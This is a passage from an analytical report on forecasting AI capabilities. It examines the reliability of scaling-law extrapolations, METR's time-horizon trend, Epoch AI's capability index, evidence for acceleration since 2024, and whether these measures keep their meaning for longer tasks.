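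Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much extrapolations can vary, using four sets of real training runs, including the Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. They first fitted the usual formula by the standard method, then searched for other coefficients that matched the data at least as well. They extended all these curves to 300 times the largest run. The highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in one dataset and 146 in another. Some of this spread came from poor optimization in the curve fitting, which better software can fix. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

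An error in a single run also distorts predictions more the further they extend beyond the data. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to five runs that each use ten times the compute of the one before. By the standard regression formula, a 1% error in the largest run's loss causes a 2% error in the loss predicted seven orders of magnitude of compute beyond that run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives the general rule that the effect depends on how far the faulty run is from the middle of the data and how far the line extends.

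All this assumes that the formula has the right form. The standard form adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, so extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. *Skaling* (2026) compares this with a form that lets size and data interact, as Kaplan's original law did. On one large grid of runs, the two forms had similar errors at the most distant test points. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid, the standard form's error at those points was about six times as large. A developer who can afford only a few runs may therefore get a large error from the formula's form without noticing.

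*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys over 50 scaling-law papers and concludes that differences in formula, training setup and fitting method can significantly change a study's findings. Many of the papers leave out details needed to reproduce their results.

### Curves that bend

Some scaling curves change slope, and a few even turn upward for a while before falling again, a pattern called double descent. In 2022 Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed broken neural scaling laws to describe them. With one bend, the formula is

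y = c + a·x^(−b) · (1 + (x/x₀)^(1/s))^(−s·Δb)

The part above the floor c falls with exponent b well below the break point x₀ and with exponent b + Δb well above it. The number s controls how gradual the change is, and more factors of the same kind add more bends.

This formula describes past bends better than it predicts new ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that a flat stretch of data could mean the curve has leveled off or is about to drop. If the data end during a rise, the fitted formula continues upward forever, though in practice such curves usually turn down again.

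Lee and colleagues generated 1.6 million artificial curves, some with bends and rises, and trained a neural network to predict how each would continue. Given a real curve, the network returns a probability distribution over possible continuations, so the forecast includes a measure of uncertainty. On double-descent data, its error was 28% lower than that of the broken neural scaling law.

But they deliberately trained the network to assume that a falling curve will keep falling in the same way. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, so allowing for one would make the forecasts too vague to be useful. This assumption is sensible for planning the next training run, but in a forecast of transformative AI it excludes the event that skeptics worry about. The network's one clear failure on these data was on a curve that fell steadily and then unexpectedly rose.

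### Why loss might follow a power law

Extrapolation would be easier to defend if theory explained the shape of the curve. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Yasaman Bahri and colleagues offer an explanation that treats the training data as points on a surface with d dimensions. A model does well close to points it has seen, so its error depends on the distance between neighboring points. Halving that distance takes 2ᵈ times as many points, or about a thousand times as many if d is 10 and a million if d is 20. Loss therefore falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent that gets smaller as d grows. In a second regime, either the amount of data or the network's width grows very large while the other stays fixed. Loss then approaches a limit set by the fixed quantity, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the growing one.

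A related theory starts from the patterns in the data. Some account for much of the variation and others for very little, and their importance declines as a power law. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, the loss then falls as a power law too, because larger models trained on more data pick up ever rarer patterns. The theory also implies that model size and data should grow together, as Hoffmann and colleagues found by experiment.

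Both theories give a causal reason to expect the curve to continue as long as the data contain finer structure of the same kind. If developers run out of such data or switch to a different kind, the theories give no reason to expect the same exponent. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) likewise notes that a change in the data or the training method can alter the curve itself. The theories also concern only loss, so even a complete proof would not show which abilities a model gains as its loss falls.

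*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes scaling laws as one of the few frameworks in deep learning that can extrapolate far. Most of the field's other predictions hold only in closely similar settings, unlike the theory of gravity, which extended from measurements on Earth to the orbit of the Moon.

### From loss to ability

"Downstream" performance, meaning how well a model does on actual tasks such as answering exam questions, doesn't follow from loss in any simple way. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task scores, once suitably transformed, closely fit a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

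A low percentage like this could mean either that abilities are unpredictable or that straight lines predict them poorly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and two others, found support for the second explanation. The researchers trained a network on thousands of records of how models' scores changed during training. Given the first 20% of a new training run, it predicts the scores for the rest. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave that curve the true future loss. They attribute about 90% of the improvement to dropping the fixed formula and learning from past scores.

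The network's 80% prediction ranges were also nearly right, containing 77.6% of results. The network predicted well for a model whose architecture differed from any in its training data, while the fixed formulas made errors about four times as large on unfamiliar kinds of model as on familiar ones.

This is real progress, but the extrapolations are short. Forecasting from the first fifth of a run extrapolates its compute by a factor of five at most. The largest model in the test had 12 billion parameters, and the tasks were mostly multiple-choice or similar. For tasks where models must produce their own answers, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that forecasts on one benchmark were useful when the smaller models were within about two orders of magnitude of the target model's compute. Beyond that, errors grew and the fitted numbers became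 unreliable.

### Are sudden abilities real?

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance but larger ones did well, and they called these abilities emergent. If important abilities arrive this way, researchers could not foresee them from small experiments.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in model performance often come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a grader accepts it only if all ten are right, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. As that chance rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.6% to 11% to 60%, so the score jumps even though the model improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the jumps disappeared.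 They also produced jumps in image models by choosing a harsh metric.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model might raise the probability of the right answer from 1% to 5%, but if it raises a wrong answer from 0.5% to 6%, it now gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of every option changes.

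Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a score can jump without a jump inside the model. But harsh metrics are sometimes the ones that matter. A program with one wrong line may be useless, and a company can't replace its engineers with an AI that gets only most steps of each project right. Forecasters therefore need to know whether smoothly improving measures can be used to predict scores on harsh metrics in advance.

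Marin forecasts test scores in two steps. It first forecasts a smooth measure, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, then converts that into a test score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. This helps because, below about 10²¹ FLOP, Delphi's scores stay near chance while the underlying probabilities steadily improve. But the second step depends on other models that already do well on the test, so nobody can fit the curve for an ability that no AI has yet shown, such as running a company's research without humans.

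### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so researchers have begun to fit separate curves for that stage. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and fitted S-shaped curves directly to success rates on held-out problems. They found that some changes to the training recipe raised the success rate at which the curve levels off, while others only helped a model reach the same level sooner. In their main test, they predicted the later results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from roughly its first half, a twofold extrapolation compared with ten-thousandfold for GPT-4's loss.

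Developers can also use more compute when a model is running, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, although someone still has to recognize the right one. OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models suggest that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as a threefold increase in reasoning tokens. But a score can't go above 100%, so any such trend has to flatten, and where it flattens depends on the test.

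These curves measure abilities more directly than loss does, but they have shorter track records, and each applies to one training recipe and one set of problems.

### Can the scaling hypothesis be proved wrong?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims that people often conflate. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law in compute. The strong one is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that the weak hypothesis is falsifiable, because loss could stop falling, but uninteresting in itself, because people care about loss only for the abilities that might come with it. The strong hypothesis is the important one, they argue, but it is unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

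The weak hypothesis is a little harder to refute than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest. A formula with a floor already predicts that loss will level off, and researchers can fit a broken scaling law to almost any bend after the fact. A prediction can clearly fail if someone commits to a number beforehand, as OpenAI and Marin did. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that AI researchers register their predictions in advance.

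Developers have started to do this for named abilities too. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test. Marin forecasts its models' results on HumanEval, school mathematics and a broad exam. These predictions can fail, so they answer part of the criticism. They don't support the strong hypothesis, though, because an ability predicted from smaller models did not emerge unexpectedly. Each prediction is a narrow claim that needs its own track record.

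A prediction about transformative AI can be exact, for example that a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP will be able to do all of an AI company's research. That prediction would be falsifiable, but scaling experiments provide almost no basis for choosing 10³⁰ over 10²⁷ or 10³⁵. The experiments vary model size and data while holding the training recipe fixed, but developers change their recipes all the time, and algorithmic progress consists largely of such changes. The experiments also measure only loss or test scores, and whether a model with a given score would transform an economy depends on what people can do with it.

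## Trend lines fitted to AI capability over time

A scaling law relates a model's loss to the compute used to train it. Forecasters can also ignore compute and fit a line to the capabilities of the best AI systems by release date. This line reflects the combined effect of everything developers changed over that period, including better algorithms, reinforcement learning and higher spending, so it can't show what would happen if one of these stopped.

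### From human times to a doubling time

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a trading simulation run 30 times faster on graphics chips takes about eight hours.

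Skilled people are timed on the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's later set lacked usable human times and that METR relied on expert estimates for those.

Each AI then attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve:

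p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes humans time t. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.86, an AI with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

To get a doubling time, METR takes the models that were the best available at their release, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line. On the later task set, the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for a GPT-4 version from March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 32 months later. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, at a rate of one every five months. The line through all the frontier models since 2023 is somewhat steeper, with a doubling every 4.3 months.

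Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use models' release dates to estimate their time horizons. The exponential pattern therefore comes from the data, not the method.

### The successive estimates

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task set with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, and published doubling times for both. Kinniment and colleagues added the latest estimate in November.

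| Estimate | Tasks | Models since | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019 | about 7 months | not shown |
| January 2026, original tasks | 170 | 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days |
| January 2026, original tasks | 170 | 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days |
| January 2026, original tasks | 170 | 2024 | 109 days | none given |
| January 2026, new tasks | 228 | 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
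| January 2026, new tasks | 228 | 2024 | 89 days | none given |
| November 2026 | longer, harder tasks added | public models | about 3.6 months (110 days) | not shown |

The headline doubling times fell from seven months to four, then to 3.6. Growth has sped up since 2019, but these estimates also differ in their tasks and start dates, so they don't establish a steady acceleration. The November figure implies slower growth than the 89-day doubling time that METR found in January for models since 2024.

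Changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the two estimates use mostly the same tasks and models. On the new tasks, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall.

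The start date matters even more. On the new tasks, METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days for the whole period since 2019 (using the old results for the earliest models). The confidence intervals on these estimates don't include the uncertainty about which start date to use. Forecasters should use the recent slope if they believe the process changed in 2024, and the long one if they consider the recent burst temporary.

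### Errors in the horizons and errors in the slope

The horizons of individual models are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By then the test was nearly saturated, with few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. In May, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

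METR (2026) tested how much its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon depends on the choice of method. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the estimate from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because this removed a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. In another test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The estimate fell to nine hours even though the change strictly improved the model's results. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

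These problems affect the trend less than they might seem to, because an error that shifts every horizon by the same factor delays a milestone without changing the slope. This is why ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found large possible errors in the horizons but little change in the doubling time.

Several possible errors grow with task length, and these would change the slope. In January, METR had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest estimates in a noisy set are likely to be too long, which would exaggerate the horizons of the best recent models and make growth look faster. ErnestScribbler suggests a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, the human times for those tasks are too short and growth has been faster than it looks. Outsiders cannot test this without more data from METR.

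Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion in the middle of the scale. Tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. On METR's trend line, both are the same tenfold gain. Some of the growth in horizons after GPT-4 therefore required little improvement in ability. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time people take, as METR assumes.

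*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives METR's original doubling times for the 80% and 50% horizons as 213 and 212 days. This close match is weaker confirmation of the trend than two separate measurements would be, because METR (2026) warns that the horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and aren't fully independent. A model that improves on very hard tasks can even end up with a lower 80% horizon.

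### Extending the line to a work-year

The number of doublings needed to reach a longer horizon is log₂(target ÷ current horizon). The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours by November 2026, so a 2,000-hour work-year is log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) = 6.2 doublings away.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Time at 3.6 months each | Time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
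| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Counting from November 2026, the best public AI would reach a one-year horizon around September 2028 at the fast rate and around June 2030 at the slow one.

METR's interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which would put work-year tasks 22 to 33 months away. Starting the trend in 2024 gives an estimate of 18 months, while starting it in 2019 gives 40. The choice of which years to include therefore adds more uncertainty than the statistical noise reflected in METR's interval.

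The starting point matters less. If the true horizon today is half or double the estimate, the forecast date moves by one doubling time. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves it further. In 2025 the 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, and for Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon was about a tenth as long. At the fast rate, an 80% horizon of one year would therefore come 8 to 12 months after a 50% horizon of one year.

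The calculation also assumes that each doubling takes as long as the one before. If the first takes 3.6 months, the work-year is 17 months away if each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 29 months away if each takes 10% more. The difference would be hard to detect over the first two or three doublings. The doubling time can't keep falling by 10% forever, because infinitely many doublings would then fit into 36 months.

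Finally, the calculation assumes that a 2,000-hour horizon would mean the same kind of thing as a 27-hour one, which is doubtful more because of the test than the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's lines to the same milestones by resampling the models 10,000 times, and states that its bands leave out uncertainty in the task sample. It presents the resulting dates as an extrapolation that holds if the trend continues, not as a forecast of when AI agents will replace software products.

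### Other curves through the same points

METR chose an exponential because, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, it fit much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejected a logistic curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, and because tiny changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings when the curve is fitted only to its early part. The second reason is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

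*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the data from early 2026 using four shapes for growth in ability: a straight line (which means the horizon grows exponentially), two curves that can bend upward, and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

| Growth in ability | 95% range for a one-month horizon | 95% range for a 125-year horizon |
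|---|---|---|
| Straight line | March 2028 – May 2029 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 – October 2028 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | May 2027 – January 2029 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Leveling off | almost never reached | almost never reached |

Going by the average dates, ability would reach the 125-year horizon more than two years later under the straight line than under the quadratic. The analyst also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the initial assumption, so the data provided almost no information about it.

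A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The analyst then added the older models, and the four shapes still fit about equally well. But the older points added a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well, so including them favored a change of slope over any of the four shapes.

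### A plateau that models have already passed

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the most direct challenge to the exponential in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published on 9 February. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, was 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so its typical error was about 5 minutes instead of 18.

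This comparison favors the sigmoid for reasons that have little to do with the future. The sigmoid has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimizing errors in minutes, whereas METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives the longest horizons the most influence on the fit. Missing a 173-minute horizon by 20% adds about 40 times as much to the total error as missing GPT-4's five-minute horizon by a factor of two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

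Still, their curve can be tested against later models. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. The frontier models released on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the original tasks, so the curve should level off at roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. When the paper came out, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was already higher, at 289 minutes, although its interval was wide enough to include the plateau. METR published its result for Opus 4.6 eleven days later, and even the lower end of that interval, 5.3 hours, is above the plateau. By November the best public models had horizons about eight times as long as the predicted maximum.

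Ge and colleagues prefer a more complex version that multiplies the abilities of the basic model by the gains from training it to reason. Each follows its own sigmoid, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. This version stays close to METR's older exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. It has predicted poorly too. If horizons doubled every seven months from the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the latest model in their data, they would reach about six hours in July 2026. Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of twice that in February, though on the newer tasks, which tend to give recent models longer horizons.

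The same results also exceeded the original exponential trend, which doubled every seven months. They rule out that growth rate and one predicted plateau, but a much higher plateau would still fit every measurement so far.

Ge and colleagues also prove a result that holds despite these failures. If overall capability is the product of several components, each of which rises and levels off at a different time, the total can keep growing rapidly until the last component levels off. A long exponential trend might therefore be a series of S-curves, and whether it continues would depend on whether another is coming. In the simplified version they use for the proof, though, the growth rate can only fall as components level off, so it can't reproduce the speed-up since 2024. Their fitted version can, because it adds reasoning as an extra boost that only some AI models have.

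### Epoch's scale

Epoch AI measures progress without human completion times. Single benchmarks are a poor basis for a long trend because a new one often goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore linked 38 benchmarks on which 179 models had 1,324 scores. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

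where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale if other models took both tests.

Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the common-sense benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. WinoGrande barely separates the two models, but harder benchmarks separate them more clearly.

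Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The method does not use models' release dates, so the linear trend is again a finding rather than an assumption. Capability on this scale tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizons fairly closely (R² = 0.85). Under the conversion Ho and colleagues fitted, a year's gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a 7.6-fold longer horizon, or a doubling about every four months.

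If the line continues, capability will reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. Ho and colleagues convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, so they seem to mean weeks of 168 hours, not working weeks. That figure is close to the work-year that METR's trend, doubling every 3.6 months, reaches in September 2028. The two estimates are only partly independent, because the conversion relies on METR's horizons, although the rate of progress comes from a much broader set of tests.

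Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. They also assume that one number can describe a model's ability. This works for most benchmarks, but Claude models do better than that number predicts on a coding test and worse on a test that involves images.

### The speed-up since 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line that could bend once, and the best fit placed the bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterward. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they required to declare an acceleration. When they tested the procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so their result alone justifies only a closer look.

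Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It compares eight curve shapes on four measures: Epoch's capability index, METR's horizons, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the analysts fitted every curve to the early data, predicted the later data, and repeated this as they added each new point. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors up to six months ahead. This method gives no advantage to a flexible curve that merely bends to fit past data, unlike the comparison by Ge and colleagues.

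Progress had clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice matters for a long forecast because two lines imply a single shift to a new constant rate, while an accelerating curve implies that the rate will keep rising.

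WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend might not be detectable. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have improved at the same pace.

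There may have been another speed-up since then. METR's November assessment of Anthropic found that scores on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The cause is uncertain. The doubling time of METR's time horizons for public models changed less, from 131 days to about 110, but a line fitted to several years of data would be slow to reflect a change in the last year.

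### Reasons to trust the lines, and a missing one

The best argument for these trends is that they have persisted through many changes in measurement. METR has enlarged its task set by a third, moved to different testing software, corrected a statistical mistake (which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%), and then added much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that capabilities were still growing exponentially in the November results. In the original study, models did worse on messier tasks that were more like real work, but improved on them at a similar rate. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, although at very different levels, and Epoch's scale shows a comparable pace using other benchmarks.

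The record is also fairly long compared with the forecast. The trend rose from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 27 hours in 44 months, which is almost nine doublings, and reaching a work-year requires six more. That is a much shorter extrapolation than in a compute model that is based on six orders of magnitude and must be extended by another six. A forecaster who allows for a range of slopes can therefore extend the line by two or three doublings with some confidence.

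The trend lines lack a causal explanation for their shape. Scaling laws don't supply one, because they don't predict how task length should grow over time. Ge and colleagues mention a partial explanation, that small gains in accuracy on single steps can compound into exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of failing at each step of a task, and any failure ends the task. It has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% doubles that to about 138 steps, and each further halving doubles it again.

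This explains why horizons can grow so fast while models seem to improve only gradually, but the simple version doesn't match the data very well. It implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas METR found a fifth in 2025 and about a tenth for Opus 4.6. More importantly, horizons will double every 3.6 months only if error rates halve just as quickly, and no theory explains why they should, or for how long.

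## Whether the measures keep their meaning on longer and harder work

Whether a 2,000-hour horizon would mean more of the same ability as a 27-hour one depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A spelling test, for example, can give very consistent results and still be a poor measure of how well someone writes.

Nguyen and Fithian list the conditions that have to hold for a test like METR's, which expresses an AI's ability in an outside unit such as human time. The tasks have to resemble real ones. One number per AI and one per task have to be enough to explain the results. Human time has to mean the same thing on every task, be measured well, and predict which tasks an AI will fail. Multiplying human time by a given factor should also always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian test only the last two conditions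 and assume the others.

### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are, as finishing positions in a race do. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, so going from 10 °C to 20 °C is as much warming as going from 20 °C to 30 °C. A ratio scale also has a true zero. A 20 kg weight is twice as heavy as a 10 kg one, but 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because 0 °C isn't a true zero.

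To say that AI progress is speeding up, people need at least an interval scale, on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability doesn't have one. If one model gets 60% on a mathematics test and another gets 40%, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it isn't 50% better. A score is only loosely related to whatever the test measures, and that is only loosely related to the ability people care about. Scores can still rank models correctly under these conditions, but the gaps between scores reflect gaps in ability only if both relationships are nearly exact.

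Epoch AI's capability scale has this problem too. What counts as an equal step on the scale depends on the S-shaped formula that converts capability into benchmark scores, and Ho and colleagues found that a clipped straight line fits the scores about equally well. Lewis considers this a minor issue because the overall picture would look much the same. The larger worry is that people design new benchmarks around what is difficult for current models, so the scale changes along with the models.

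Time horizons look safer because hours have a true zero. But Lewis points out that when the plain percentage of METR's tasks each model passes is plotted over time, progress looks like two straight lines, with the steeper one starting around 2024. Each extra six percentage points corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, because each doubling of task length covers a fairly similar number of METR's tasks. A model that passes the next batch of tasks therefore also raises its horizon by about one doubling.

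*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's logistic formula. This is only partly right, because the formula helps explain why steady gains in score produce exponential growth in the time horizon, but it doesn't make scores rise steadily from year to year.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in METR's measure comes from how long people take on harder tasks. The time someone needs may grow exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and that person's ability. An adult recalls a multiplication answer far faster than a child can work it out, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student finds manageable. Research on how long people take to answer test questions broadly supports this pattern. If it holds for METR's tasks, an AI whose ability grew in equal steps would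 still show exponential growth in the length of the tasks it could complete, measured by the hours people need for them.

Treating the length of a time horizon as a direct measure of ability also has strange consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so one version update would count as a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI.

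The speed-up of 2024 may also be partly an artifact. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, but its longer ones need many steps in a row, so small gains on each step compound. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks, which they did at about the time of the apparent speed-up. Lewis suspects a similar effect in Epoch AI's index, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. If so, the two measures share a distortion and don't confirm each other. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and it is also compatible with a real acceleration.

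All this weakens claims about how fast AI is improving more than it weakens forecasts of dates. The date when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours depends on whether the trend in hours continues, even if hours aren't units of ability. But a forecast of transformative AI also needs an argument that an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon could be transformative, and the trend provides no support for that.

### Time and money as real units

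The best reply to Lewis is that hours and dollars are real units, even if "capability" has none. Employers pay for labor by the hour. METR describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and predicting economic effects may not require a deeper notion of intelligence. Lewis grants that it is reasonable to start by assuming that an AI is twice as productive if it can do tasks that are twice as long.

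Horizons are only loosely related to useful labor, though. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. The AI may need human help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated, so each one takes longer to fix. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Lewis adds that while horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

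On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of priced software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price was unrelated to whether a model succeeded at it. METR had expected price to be a decent stand-in for engineers' hours, and Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, still doesn't know why it wasn't.

Lewis regards economic results, such as revenue and unemployment, as the least bad measures. It is obvious why a doubling of unemployment would matter. But many things besides AI affect these figures, and they may shift only after the change a forecaster wanted to predict.

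### Where human time stops tracking difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They replaced the assumed straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that could take any shape in which difficulty never fell as human time rose.

The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a small improvement there makes the horizon much longer.

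A flexible curve will always fit the data used to create it better than a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks that weren't used to fit it. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both versions of their model were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for these AIs fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

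The trend itself holds up surprisingly well despite this. Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't involve hours, and once rescaled, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's plot may record ability on these tasks well even where its hours are wrong. But this doesn't much help someone forecasting when AI will reach a work-year horizon, because that milestone is defined in hours.

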